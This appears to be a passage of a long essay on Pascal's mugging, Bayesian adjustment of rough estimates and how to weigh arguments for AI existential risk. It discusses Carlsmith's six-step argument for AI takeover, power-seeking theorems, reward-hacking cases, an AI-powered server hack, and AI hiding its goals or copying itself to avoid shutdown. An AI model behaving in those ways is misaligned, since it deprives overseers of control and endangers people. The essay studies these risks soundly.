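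Critics replied that this is much easier to see in hindsight. Only three suitable isotopes survive in nature in any quantity, and only one of them, uranium-235, can be made into a bomb. Its atoms have to split when they absorb slow neutrons and release enough new neutrons to keep the reaction going. Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* quotes Fermi's colleague Herbert Anderson, who wrote that nothing known at the time guaranteed that fission would release neutrons at all, so someone would have to measure it.

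The critics seem right that 10% was a reasonable estimate. Even one of Yudkowsky's allies, Michael Vassar, thought it "not such a bad estimate" and objected instead to a scientific culture in which people avoid thinking about a possibility until they are ready to do experiments. But Fermi did propose an experiment, and the results soon replaced his guess. A rough 10% was good enough for deciding to investigate, though it would have been a poor basis for predicting the course of a war.

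The example is also one in which the alarming possibility turned out to be real. One commenter offered nuclear fusion as a counterexample, because people have been predicting since the mid-twentieth century that commercial fusion power is about thirty years away. Defenders of fusion blame the delay on a lack of money. Either way, famous surprises can't show how often a 10% guess about new technology comes true.

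### Carlsmith's six steps

One way to make a guess easier to examine is to divide it into smaller ones. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, did this for the danger that AI systems take control from humanity. His argument has six steps, all of which must happen by 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that can make plans, understands how power works, and outperforms the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as science, strategy or persuasion.
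2. People have strong incentives to build and use such systems.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power, and cause, say, more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. The problem grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. This loss amounts to an existential catastrophe.

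Carlsmith estimated the probability of each of the six steps, assuming the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the results. He got about 5%, which he called "highly-unstable", and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. If all six steps had the same probability, each would have to be about 61% to give 5%, and about 68% to give 10%. Changing each step from 61% to 68% therefore doubles the risk, but few people could say what evidence would justify the higher figure rather than the lower one.

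Multiplying probabilities can make an estimate too low. If someone divides the same story into ten steps and still gives each 61%, the result falls to 0.7%, although the actual risk hasn't changed. Smaller steps should usually get higher probabilities, but people often forget to raise them. They may also leave out other routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith's figure covers only one kind of AI catastrophe, so the total risk from AI could be higher.

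Multiplying the probabilities of separate steps can also make an estimate too high. Many people are reluctant to call a step very unlikely when they don't understand it well. Someone who never gives any step less than 30% can't get a six-step estimate below about one in 1,400, so they would never reach a Pascalian probability, however far-fetched the story.

Both mistakes came up when a LessWrong commenter estimated the chance that cryonics works. Multiplying the probabilities of four steps, 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.2, gives nearly 5%. One reader said the list left out a necessary step, since many people die in circumstances that make good preservation impossible. Yudkowsky said it left out other ways to succeed. For example, if the company storing a body fails, another may take over, as had happened once.

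The main benefit of Carlsmith's method is that people can look for evidence about one step at a time. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) restates his premises as separate claims, including that some capable systems will develop goals that conflict with human goals, and that some of these will seek power to achieve them. It adds the claim that some systems will know whether they are in training or in real use.

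### Whether AI would seek power

The third and fourth steps rest largely on instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, so AI systems with many different goals would seek it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that this leaves out most of what the argument needs. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To support fears of extinction, advocates have to show that AI systems would probably want power so much that they would disempower all of humanity to get it. He calls this claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

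One argument for AI risk starts from the fact that training often goes wrong. An AI that earned rewards for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to collect keys when it was supposed to use them to open chests. Thorstad replies that many such examples involve very simple systems, and that language models understand instructions much better. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was superintelligent and had to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he suggested giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

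Alexander Turner and colleagues made a more formal argument in 2021. They proved that, in a certain sense, keeping options open is the best way to pursue most possible goals. For example, an AI might be able to either shut down for good or stay on and choose among nine other states, and it will end up in whichever of the ten has the highest reward. If the rewards are shuffled among the states, shutting down has the highest reward in only a tenth of the arrangements. In the rest, the AI does better by staying on. They conjectured from results like this that very capable systems would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

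Thorstad objects that we can't tell which goals an AI will have by counting the possible ones. A person who could help an old woman across the street could also rob, blackmail or murder her. There are more ways to harm her than to help her, but that doesn't make a normally raised person likely to harm her. The likelihood of harm depends on how people acquire their values, or how developers train an AI, and the theorem doesn't model training.

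He also imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the AI can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same counting argument implies that most AI systems would prefer to go there, which would give developers an easy way to make them harmless. But if a clever AI would see Dreamland as just another way of being switched off, then counting states is not a good guide to its behaviour.

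These are strong objections to the claim that almost any advanced AI would try to take over, but they don't show that a takeover is extremely unlikely. Thorstad concludes only that the leading arguments fall short and that better ones are needed because of the attention governments give to the risk. Bad training could still give an AI dangerous goals even if most possible AIs wouldn't have them. Someone who accepted all of Thorstad's criticisms might reasonably lower an estimate from 10% to 1%, but would need further reasons to lower it to one in 10¹⁸.

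### What observed behaviour adds

The tomato and key experiments are at least evidence about what real systems do, and Thorstad describes others like them. One system was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and was rewarded according to how high the top of the red brick was when released. It learned to stand the brick on end and then let it fall. Another system learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful. When it was moved to new surroundings, it kept chopping as fast as it could until it had deforested them.

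More recent evidence involves far more capable systems. A large language model powered a hack of the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Harford wonders whether Hubinger's warning in September 2026 drew a strong reaction because it followed this "unsettling" hack. The hack is a sign of what such models can do, so it bears mainly on Carlsmith's first step. It is weaker evidence about the later steps unless we know whether a person or the AI chose the target.

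The experiments support another part of Carlsmith's argument by showing that developers can get behaviour nobody intended even in a simple task with a clear reward. GPT-4o's refusal to give everyone tumours is some evidence of safety, but a model's good answer to a question about ethics is weak evidence of how it will act in the middle of a long task. Thorstad also accepts that an AI with dangerous goals might have a reason to hide them.

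But none of these experiments shows an AI trying to gain lasting power over people, which Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires, or causing anything close to the $1 trillion of damage in Carlsmith's fourth step. It is still a matter of judgement whether such behaviour would grow into something worse in more powerful systems or whether developers would correct it first.

How much such observations should change someone's estimate depends on how much more likely they were if AI is heading for catastrophe than if it isn't. If they were twice as likely, someone who had put the risk at 1% should raise it to about 2%, and someone who had put it at one in 10¹⁸ should raise it to two in 10¹⁸. Evidence of that strength can't bring the two estimates close to agreement. But AI now comes closer to passing Szabo's third test than it did in 2012, because developers can run experiments whose results should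 change the estimate. A model that hid what it had done, or copied itself to avoid being shut down, would be much stronger evidence of risk than one that found a shortcut in a brick-stacking task. Years of increasingly capable models stopping when they met a restriction would be evidence of lower risk.

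## Adjusting an estimate for its shakiness

A donor deciding whether to fund AI safety work may have only a rough estimate of what it achieves. In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky argued that donors should adjust a rough estimate towards what they would have expected without it, and adjust it more the rougher it is. He thought they should do this even if the estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, which some might see as a reason to take it at face value. This method is called Bayesian adjustment, after Bayes' rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. Karnofsky thought it would also stop anyone from paying Pascal's mugger.

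### How the adjustment works

Most people would choose a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over a new one with three reviews averaging 5. BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, handles such cases with a formula that in effect gives every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average score, 3.66. Three five-star reviews then produce a score of (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) / 13, or 3.97, while 200 reviews averaging 4.75 produce a score of 4.70.

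Nobody can count the reviews behind an estimate of a charity's value, so Karnofsky measures its reliability by the standard deviation of its error, which is roughly the size of a typical mistake. The variance is the square of that. He also needs a prior, meaning the spread of values the donor would have expected before seeing the estimate. If the prior and the error both follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, the adjusted value is an average in which each figure counts in inverse proportion to its variance:

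**adjusted value = (prior mean / prior variance + estimate / error variance) ÷ (1 / prior variance + 1 / error variance)**

Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for GiveWell.

In Karnofsky's example, the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the estimate is 10. If the estimate's error also has a standard deviation of 1, the prior and the estimate count equally and the adjusted value is 5. If the error has a standard deviation of 3, its variance is 9, so the prior counts nine times as much as the estimate and the adjusted value is 1.

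| Standard deviation of the error | Weight on the estimate | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 8 |
| 1 | 50% | 5 |
| 3 | 10% | 1 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.1 |

The estimate is unbiased in every row, but it still needs adjusting. Very high returns are rare, so a very high estimate more often comes from a large error than from an extraordinary charity.

Further evidence can raise the adjusted value. Nine independent estimates of 10, each with an error of 3, have a combined error of 1, so their adjusted value is 5, compared with 1 for a single estimate. But nine estimates that share a mistaken assumption are little better than one. Many AI safety specialists who give similar probabilities of catastrophe have read the same arguments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

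Karnofsky didn't expect donors to do this calculation, because they would have to choose a prior. The prior for a charity that treats intestinal worms could be the average value of such charities, of health charities or of all charities, and nobody knows any of these averages. The choice matters a great deal. A commenter on the GiveWell post started from an estimate of $100 per life saved and assumed that only one charity in twenty was that good. A typical charity would then spend about $4,500 to save a life if most charities' costs fell within a ten-thousandfold range, but about $260 if they fell within a tenfold range.

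### The mugger's claim

For Pascal's mugging, Karnofsky keeps the prior at a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The stranger's claim implies that paying him has a value of x, but the true value could easily be 0 or 2x, so the error has a standard deviation of x. The formula then gives

**(x / x²) ÷ (1 + 1 / x²) = x / (1 + x²)**

which is just under 1/x when x is large. A claim of 1 has an adjusted value of 0.5, a claim of 10 has an adjusted value of about 0.1, and a claim of one million has an adjusted value of about one millionth. The mugger weakens his case by naming more victims.

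People who distrust a huge estimate often assume a 99.99% chance that it is worthless and multiply it by the remaining 0.01%. Karnofsky thinks this looks cautious but isn't, because a mugger's claim of one million would still be worth 100, and the mugger could double that by doubling the claim.

The result depends on two assumptions. One is that the error grows in proportion to the claim. If its standard deviation stayed at 10, claims of 1,000 and 10,000 would have adjusted values of about 10 and 99. The assumption is reasonable for a mugger, since only his word supports the number. It fits AI risk less well, because a danger to eight billion people is not necessarily a thousand times harder to estimate than a danger to eight million.

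The other assumption is that the prior follows a bell curve, which makes extreme values almost impossible.

### Fat tails

On Karnofsky's bell curve, a value of 10 is about 10²² times less likely than a value of 0. When Karnofsky posted the argument on LessWrong as *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally*, Yudkowsky objected that the prior and the estimate in one of the examples were unlikely to both be right. If the prior and the error both have a standard deviation of 1, an estimate as high as 10 should occur about once in a trillion times. Yudkowsky argued that a donor who got such an estimate should suspect a mistake rather than settle on a figure halfway between 0 and 10. Another reader thought the example was only meant to illustrate the method.

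The philosopher Toby Ord agreed that donors should adjust their estimates, but he wrote in a comment on the GiveWell post that the bell curve was the wrong prior for the mugging, even on a logarithmic scale. Many critics preferred a prior with fat tails, in which extreme values are rare but far more likely than on a bell curve.

Suppose the prior probability that an action has a value of at least x falls in proportion to 1/x^1.5. The adjusted value of the mugger's claim still falls as the claim grows, but only about as fast as 1/√x. If the prior probability falls as slowly as 1/√x, the adjusted value rises with the claim. Leaving out constant factors, the results look like this:

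| Mugger's claim | Bell curve | Prior falls as 1/x^1.5 | Prior falls as 1/√x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 1,000 |

With the prior in the last column, the mugger can win by naming a bigger number. The Solomonoff prior that Yudkowsky used to set up the mugging has the same problem. Karnofsky agreed that the crucial question was whether the probability of a huge impact falls faster than the impact grows. He thought it would under any reasonable prior, because a prior without this property would have strange consequences. Critics answered that people should base probabilities on what they know about the world, not on whether the resulting decisions are sensible.

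Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, replied that an estimate so vague that it fits almost any value should hardly change a donor's prior, whether or not the prior is a bell curve. This is right for the first two priors in the table. But he later added a note that his worked figures were medians, because very fat tails produce unrealistically high means. He believed that the same general points held for means but hadn't built an example. This is a serious gap, because expected value is a mean, and a median leaves out the remote, enormous payoffs that make the mugging a puzzle.

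The adjustment has a different effect on an actual estimate for AI safety. Suppose, for illustration, that a typical charity saves one life per $10,000. Salamon's figure of eight lives per dollar is 80,000 times better. Estimates this far apart are easier to compare in powers of ten, and Karnofsky allows using the formula that way. If Salamon's error is as wide as the prior, the adjustment reduces 80,000 to its square root, about 280, and saving a life costs about $35. If the error is three times as wide as the prior, saving a life costs about $3,200, which is worse than the $2,000 bednets in Wilkinson's example. These are medians too, and the expected number of lives saved per dollar would be higher. Salamon's estimate could be very unreliable and still have some value after adjustment, but how much depends on how unreliable it is.

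### Whether the adjustment rules out AI safety charities

In 2013 MIRI paid for a reply on LessWrong, which argued that charities working on existential risk could still be the best choice after a Bayesian adjustment. One of its objections was that donors might count their doubts twice. People who estimate a charity's value have often already lowered the figure because it seemed too good to be true, and a donor who adjusts it then lowers it again for the same reason.

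The main argument was that only an extreme prior could make these charities look bad, and that nobody had good grounds for one. A thought experiment illustrates this with a coin that always lands heads if people can prevent the loss of a vast future, and is otherwise fair. Someone who put the chance that people can prevent it at one in 10²² would need to see about 73 heads in a row to reach even odds. Most people would change their minds much sooner. If 30 heads would bring someone to even odds, their prior is about one in a billion.

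Extreme priors can also have absurd consequences. If humanity has a reasonable chance of a long future, then some work to protect it, such as tracking asteroids, has been enormously valuable for its cost. A bell-curve prior about how effective charities are gives such value almost no probability. Anyone who held that prior firmly would have to conclude from it alone that humanity has no long future.

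Karnofsky replied that he had always agreed that the adjustment doesn't rule out existential risk charities. He meant it to rule out charities that have no strong argument that they can succeed and rely instead on the claim that even a tiny chance of success would be enough. In his view, a vast possible gain neither disqualifies a charity nor shows that it is a good one.

He also explained that his prior concerned how much better one action is than another, not how many lives an action might save. Saving a child from malaria also has further effects, some of which might reach the far future. So the gap in value between bednets and AI safety could be much smaller than you'd expect from the number of future people. This answers the argument about asteroids, because a long future would raise the value of many actions at once. But it doesn't show that the gap is small, because work aimed at preventing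 extinction should usually do more to prevent it than other work.

By this stage Karnofsky and Yudkowsky disagreed more about MIRI than about the mugging. Yudkowsky had also rejected arguments from tiny probabilities in the discussion of *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally*. When a reader asked what people should do if they thought MIRI's chance of success was small, he suggested that they look for another group with a better chance, or give to whichever group seemed most competent.

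### The optimizer's curse

Even if every estimate is unbiased, the highest one, which a donor is likely to pick, is probably too high. Suppose ten charities each have a true value of 1, and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 2.5 on average, so a donor who chooses that charity will usually be disappointed. With 1,000 charities, the highest estimate will be about 4.2. This effect, called the optimizer's curse, grows worse as the donor compares more options.

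It also favours the least reliable estimates. If nine of the ten charities have an error of 1 and the other has an error of 10, that one ranks first more than four times in ten, although it is no better than the rest. When it does, its estimate is too high by about nine on average. Someone who compares hundreds of causes and finds that AI safety has the highest expected value should therefore expect to have overestimated that value, even if everyone who supplied the figures was honest and careful.

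Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) observes that donors who never write down a number can have the same problem, because they still compare uncertain options and pick the one that looks best. It treats Karnofsky's adjustment as a proposed solution, although his post doesn't mention the curse by name. The adjustment removes the curse if the prior is right, but a wrong prior can leave some of the error in place or penalise a charity that really is exceptional.

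GiveWell had seen high cost-effectiveness estimates fail in practice. Its *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* mentions major problems GiveWell had found in one of the most prominent sources of such estimates for foreign aid. If experts can make serious mistakes about existing health programmes, they can presumably make larger ones about AI.

### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

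In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*, Karnofsky later described a less mathematical way to limit the influence of weak estimates. In sequence thinking, a person makes a decision by building a single model, putting in a best guess for each part and accepting the result. In cluster thinking, a person looks at the decision from several perspectives and weighs their conclusions, limiting how far any uncertain one can sway the result.

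His example compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research to make space colonisation more likely. A sequence thinker estimates how many lives each saves per dollar, then lowers both estimates to allow for error. He halves the vaccination estimate twice, which leaves a quarter of it. He cuts the space estimate by 95% because it is speculative, then by 75% because the organisation may be incompetent, by 80% because experts prefer the other charity and by 95% because charities of its kind have a worse record. That leaves 1/8,000 of the original estimate. The space charity still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times higher, which is easy to reach when the calculation includes everyone who might live on other planets.

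A cluster thinker also counts the calculation as a point in favour of the space charity, but doesn't let the size of the result outweigh everything else. They give a weak argument that one cause is 100,000 times better than another no more weight than a weak argument that it is ten times better.

Karnofsky gives several reasons for preferring this method for making a final choice. One missing step can badly distort a long calculation, and missing steps usually make an unusual plan look better than it is. Good forecasters tend to combine several models and distrust one that differs wildly from the rest. He also imagines a drunk person who has found an argument for jumping from a height. That person could try to adjust the argument to account for being drunk, but would do better to follow a firm rule against jumping.

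He accepts that the cap can have strange results, such as giving equal weight to the fact that one charity is better run and the claim that the other's goal is 200 billion times as important. He also thinks the world needs more sequence thinking, because it produces new ideas and makes assumptions easier to criticise.

Karnofsky applies the cap to the move that Thorstad calls the nontrivial probability gambit. Someone who isn't confident enough to put a donation's chance of saving 10⁵⁰ lives below one in a million concludes that it saves 10⁴⁴ in expectation. They go from being confused about the probability to being nearly certain about what to do. Karnofsky would refuse such an offer from a stranger. But he doesn't object to small probabilities as such, and would happily pay $1 for a 10/N chance of saving N lives, however large N was, if he knew that the probability was reliable.

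### AI risk with and without a cap

In sequence thinking, the case for AI safety is a single product, so a value that includes everyone who might ever live can outweigh almost any doubt about the probabilities. Cluster thinking treats that calculation as one perspective among many:

| Perspective | What it favours |
|---|---|
| Estimates that count all future people | AI safety, very strongly but with little reliability |
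| Estimates that count only people alive today | AI safety, if the work has a fair chance of success |
| Forecasts by people outside AI safety | AI safety, since few of them put the risk anywhere near zero |
| Taking precautions against the worst dangers one can think of | AI safety |
| The record of predicted disasters and grand plans | Other causes |
| A preference for work whose results people can check | Other causes |
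| The chance that the work does harm | Other causes, or more cautious projects |

Karnofsky himself offers the rule about precautions as a reason to work on global catastrophes even without precise estimates. The perspectives are only partly independent, because the arguments behind the estimates have also persuaded some forecasters.

To illustrate the effect of a cap with invented numbers, suppose a donor compares AI safety with bednets from five perspectives. AI safety is 10¹⁵ times better when the donor counts all future people, 50 times better when only present people count, and twice as good under the rule about precautions. It is ten times worse on the record of grand plans and five times worse on the ability to check results. Without a cap, the factor of 10¹⁵ outweighs the other four. If the donor caps each perspective at a factor of ten and takes the geometric mean, which suits ratios,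 AI safety is only about 1.3 times better. If the donor also drops the perspective that counts all future people, AI safety is about 0.8 times as good as bednets.

So the cap turns an overwhelming case into a close one, which ordinary evidence about AI could settle either way. It also means that a long record of failed predictions of doom isn't enough by itself to rule out AI safety work. A donor who reasons like this might support AI safety alongside other causes but would have no reason to call global poverty a "rounding error", as people did when talking to Matthews in 2015.

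But the cap is partly arbitrary. If the donor counts failed predictions of doom and failed philanthropic schemes as separate perspectives, each ten times worse for AI safety, the 1.3 falls to about 0.9 and bednets become the better choice, even though there is no new evidence. A critic of cluster thinking can fairly say that the cap hides the difficult judgements instead of removing them. If the far future depends on what people do about AI, a cap could also lead donors to neglect the most important thing they could do.

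### How Karnofsky came to support AI safety work

Karnofsky's view of AI risk changed over the following years. He described the change in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that grew out of GiveWell. In 2012 he had published a long list of reasons for not supporting MIRI. He had noticed that few people with relevant expertise endorsed its ideas, and assumed that experts knew of strong arguments against them.

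After moving to San Francisco in 2013, Karnofsky met more people who worked in AI and found that many of their colleagues had no such arguments and were either uninterested or afraid of looking unserious. He had expected AI researchers to ignore or dismiss Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, but it attracted a lot of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that giving AI the right goals was a real problem. Karnofsky didn't find the critics' arguments convincing. He concluded that no established field had the expertise he had been looking for, so the lack of endorsements was much weaker evidence than he had thought.

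He also changed his mind about the people making the argument. He found that staff at MIRI and at Bostrom's research institute in Oxford rarely argued that a tiny chance was enough, and usually tried to show that the key scenarios had a probability of at least 1% or 10%.

In May 2016, Karnofsky announced in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that Open Philanthropy would make AI risk a major priority. He was concerned with "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he put the chance of it arriving within 20 years at 10% or more "with moderate robustness", and at 1% or more "with high robustness". Giving two figures let him separate his best guess from a lower one that he thought further evidence was unlikely to overturn.

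His other reasons were that few people were working on the problem and that useful work was possible. He had long doubted the possibility of useful work most, since preparing for a distant technology could easily be futile. He came to think that researchers could already study some of the technical problems, and that donors could help by slowly building a field. His team asked 35 AI researchers for their views and spoke to 25. The team met fewer strong sceptics than it expected, although a few prominent researchers who might have been sceptical declined to talk. He also worried that his team was in an "echo chamber" and that publicity about AI risk could lead to harmful regulation.

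Karnofsky's reasons fit his earlier views better than the change of priorities might suggest. He had decided that the argument was stronger than he thought, not that vast stakes could make up for a weak one. But his 10% and 1% are chances that transformative AI arrives, not that it causes a catastrophe or that a grant prevents one. If transformative AI had a 10% chance of arriving and, if it arrived, a 5% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, a grant programme that could remove 1% of that danger would have a one-in-20,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. That is an ordinary small probability, but the 5% and the 1% reduction are invented, and Karnofsky gave no figures for either.

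In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) listed AI risk first. He later left Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, to continue his work on AI risk at the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute on international affairs (*Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*), and has since joined Anthropic. In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025 (*Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*), he said that humanity is handling the arrival of human-level AI about as badly as possible, but that he still thinks the odds of it going well are roughly even.

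Amodei's views changed too. In a comment on the 2011 GiveWell post, he wrote that the existential risks he took seriously were mainly asteroid impacts and nuclear war. He didn't expect ever to have to choose, in practice, between a charity that reduced such risks and one that relieved poverty. He now puts the chance of AI going very badly at one in four.

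## Whether larger claims and interested claimants deserve less belief

Karnofsky's adjustment stops the mugger only if a huge impact is improbable enough to begin with, and Karnofsky's critics wanted a reason to believe that it is. Two possible reasons are that the mugger can name any number he likes and that he gets the money if his victim believes him.

The mugger's interest in being believed isn't enough to justify refusing him, though it is the more obvious reason for doubt. One commenter on Yudkowsky's original post argued that nobody should presume a stranger is honest when he has such a plain incentive to lie. Another replied that even if he is almost certainly lying, the chance that he isn't is still too high when the threat is this large. If suspicion cuts the probability by a factor of a thousand, the mugger can make his promise a thousand times bigger, so refusing him is justified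 only if the probability falls as fast as the promise grows.

### The leverage penalty

In a comment on the same post, the economist Robin Hanson suggested why it might. He proposed assuming that situations in which vast numbers of people get hurt have little correlation with what any random person claims to be able to bring about. He thought this more promising than other readers' proposal that such situations are improbable. Brian Tomasik quotes the comment in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (2016).

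Suppose that the lives of N people depend on one person's choice, and that they have no such power over anyone. Someone who knows only that they live in this world has about one chance in N of being the person who chooses. Yudkowsky called the resulting reduction in probability a "leverage penalty". If k is a constant that allows for a few people sharing the decision, the expected number of lives at stake is

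**(k / N) × N = k**

The mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number. Tomasik makes the same point by comparing genuine muggings with false ones. A universe with room for N victims also has room for a huge number of people who meet liars and pranksters or hallucinate the encounter. The larger N is, the more of these people there can be for each genuine mugging.

The penalty alone doesn't justify keeping the money. If k is 1, five dollars saves one life in expectation, which is a bargain. Yudkowsky therefore combines it with the usual penalty for complicated hypotheses. If the story about magic powers has a one-in-a-trillion chance of being true before the leverage penalty, five dollars saves a trillionth of a life in expectation.

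Bostrom's mugger offers the happy days to Pascal himself, so the offer doesn't involve a large number of powerless people. But Yudkowsky also states the penalty in a form that covers events of any kind, on the grounds that any one event is unlikely to be the one that N others depend on. On that version, Pascal should doubt that a single evening will decide a quintillion later days.

### Pascal's Muggle

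Yudkowsky himself raised the main objection to the penalty in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), which is that someone who applies it can't accept the mugger's offer even after seeing the mugger perform magic.

The mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives, or 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰, for five dollars. The victim puts the chance of having so much influence at one in a googolplex and refuses. The mugger then tears open the sky, and people in the next street start screaming, but the victim still refuses. To raise those odds to even, the victim would need evidence that is a googolplex times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Yudkowsky estimates that a century of human experience could supply a factor of at most 10 to the power of 10²⁶, so no display could be enough.

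A few days later the victim, who works at a physics institute, hears from a colleague who has explained dark energy. Her equations are simple and fit all the telescope data, but they also imply that humanity's descendants could use dark energy to support a googolplex of people, which would give everyone now on Earth enormous influence. So the victim has to reject the equations, however well they fit.

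Yudkowsky found a partial way out. Suppose the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely if the mugger is honest. The probability that he is honest then rises from 1/N to a billion/N, which makes the offer worth a billion lives, so the victim pays. The decision now depends on the strength of the evidence rather than the size of the promise, which seems sensible, although the victim still says that the mugger is almost certainly lying. Yudkowsky distrusted this result because he thought that anyone who saw the sky open should conclude that the original estimate had been a mistake. But he had no better proposal than combining the two penalties, and he called the problem "wide-open".

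### The generation that decides everything

Some people who work on AI risk claim that those alive now will determine the whole future, which sounds like the kind of leverage that the penalty makes improbable. Yudkowsky calculated that if the reachable universe could support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and its fate depends on the hundred billion humans who have lived so far, then the prior probability of being one of those humans is about one in 10⁶⁸.

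Ordinary observation can overcome the low prior probability of living near the beginning of a universe with a vast future population. This takes 226 bits of evidence, where each bit doubles the odds, and the eyes send the brain about a million bits a second. Almost nobody in such a universe would see the Earth of today, so anyone who does has excellent evidence of living near the beginning. The further chance of being among the 10,000 people who do most to save the future is one in ten million, which is a much smaller improbability to overcome.

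However, the fact that we live early doesn't show that early people decide what happens later. The philosopher William MacAskill (2020) doubted that they do in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* He measures influence by how much good a person can expect to do with given resources, and starts by assuming that he is as likely to be any one person as any other. If 100 trillion people are still to come, his chance of being among the million most influential is one in 100 million. To raise that to one in ten, he would need evidence that is ten million times more likely if he is among them than if he isn't. A good medical trial that just reaches statistical significance supplies a factor of about three, and the arguments about AI were informal.

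MacAskill's comparison with playing cards directly answers Yudkowsky's. Any particular order of a shuffled pack has a probability of about one in 10⁶⁸, yet people who see a jumbled order believe what they see. If the cards come out in perfect order, they suspect that nobody shuffled the pack. MacAskill thinks the belief that one lives at the most important time in history is "fishy" in the same way, because bad reasoning would also explain it. The present is easier to notice than the distant future, and people have made this mistake before. More than 2,000 years ago, the Chinese statesman Li Si told his ruler that the chance to unite the world was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

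In *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) replies that MacAskill's calculation assumes humanity survives, whereas people who think this century is decisive usually think so because humanity might not. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation, 7.7 billion people when Mogensen did the calculation, is the last. If it is, one person in 7,700 is among the million most influential from now on, so the overall prior is at least one in 77,000. The evidence then has to be about 8,600 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, rather than ten million times.

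A sceptic about AI disputes the 10% chance of extinction. But with a 0.1% chance, the prior is still about one in eight million, and it becomes astronomically small only if extinction is astronomically unlikely. Even if the prior is high, there may be no way to prevent extinction.

MacAskill was mainly asking whether altruists should spend their money now or save it. At a return of 5% a year, savings grow about 17,000-fold in two centuries, so a donor who expects better opportunities later should wait. He also saw strong reasons to think the present is unusual, especially its rapid economic growth. If the world economy grew by just 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10¹⁹ times today's output for every atom in the galaxy, so growth like today's must be a brief phase.

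By 2025 he had largely changed his mind. He told 80,000 Hours that people who reasoned in detail about how a technology works had predicted COVID-19, solar power and AI better than people who expected broad trends to continue. Investment in AI was also growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. He added that superforecasters didn't share his new view.

Tomasik argues for a milder form of the penalty on different grounds. If advanced civilisations run many simulations of their own past, most people who seem to live before a vast future are in simulations that will soon end, so they have no such future to influence. That makes helping people now relatively more valuable. But by his rough calculation, work on the far future is still more valuable by several orders of magnitude. He considers the far-future argument a "pretty mild form" of Pascal's mugging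 because its claim is vastly more probable than the mugger's.

### Eight billion people

The leverage penalty barely weakens an argument that counts only people alive today. Overcoming a penalty of one in eight billion takes 33 bits of evidence, about as much as seeing the results of 33 coin tosses. The relationship is also mutual, since the eight billion can vote, protest or work on the problem themselves, and a catastrophe would also kill the people trying to prevent it.

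If everyone alive had an equal share in deciding whether humanity survives, each person would have about one chance in eight billion of deciding the outcome, and would save about one life in expectation. But if 10,000 people do nearly all the AI safety work, each has a share of one in 10,000, which is 800,000 times larger, and an employment contract is good enough evidence that someone is one of them. To get a worker's chance of deciding the outcome, that share still has to be multiplied by the chance that the whole field makes the difference, and the penalty doesn't determine that chance.

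An advocate who counts only people alive today cannot raise the stakes at will, because the Earth's population is known. One who also counts future people has something closer to the mugger's freedom to name a number, since including other galaxies or digital minds can add many zeros to the total without making a donation any more likely to help. Other people can at least check the astronomy, unlike the mugger's claims about the Seventh Dimension.

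### Who gains from the warning

The mugger is also suspicious because he profits if his victim believes him, and this concern applies more easily to AI. A charity that works on AI risk needs donors who think the danger is real, and its staff's jobs depend on that belief.

Companies may have more to gain from talk of doomsday. In *Will AI Kill Us All?* (2026), the philosopher Michael LaBossiere suggests that it could lead governments to pass rules that rich AI companies can meet and new competitors can't. It could also distract people from theft, bias and invasions of privacy. He also suggests that it works as advertising, because a product described as powerful enough to kill everyone sounds capable of replacing many employees.

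Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, notes that the latest warnings came just as AI companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. He also finds it odd that people who fear AI-designed viruses raise the alarm about AI rather than about how little the world spends on studying such viruses. Benthall develops software for modelling how to govern AI, and admits he may benefit from the fear himself.

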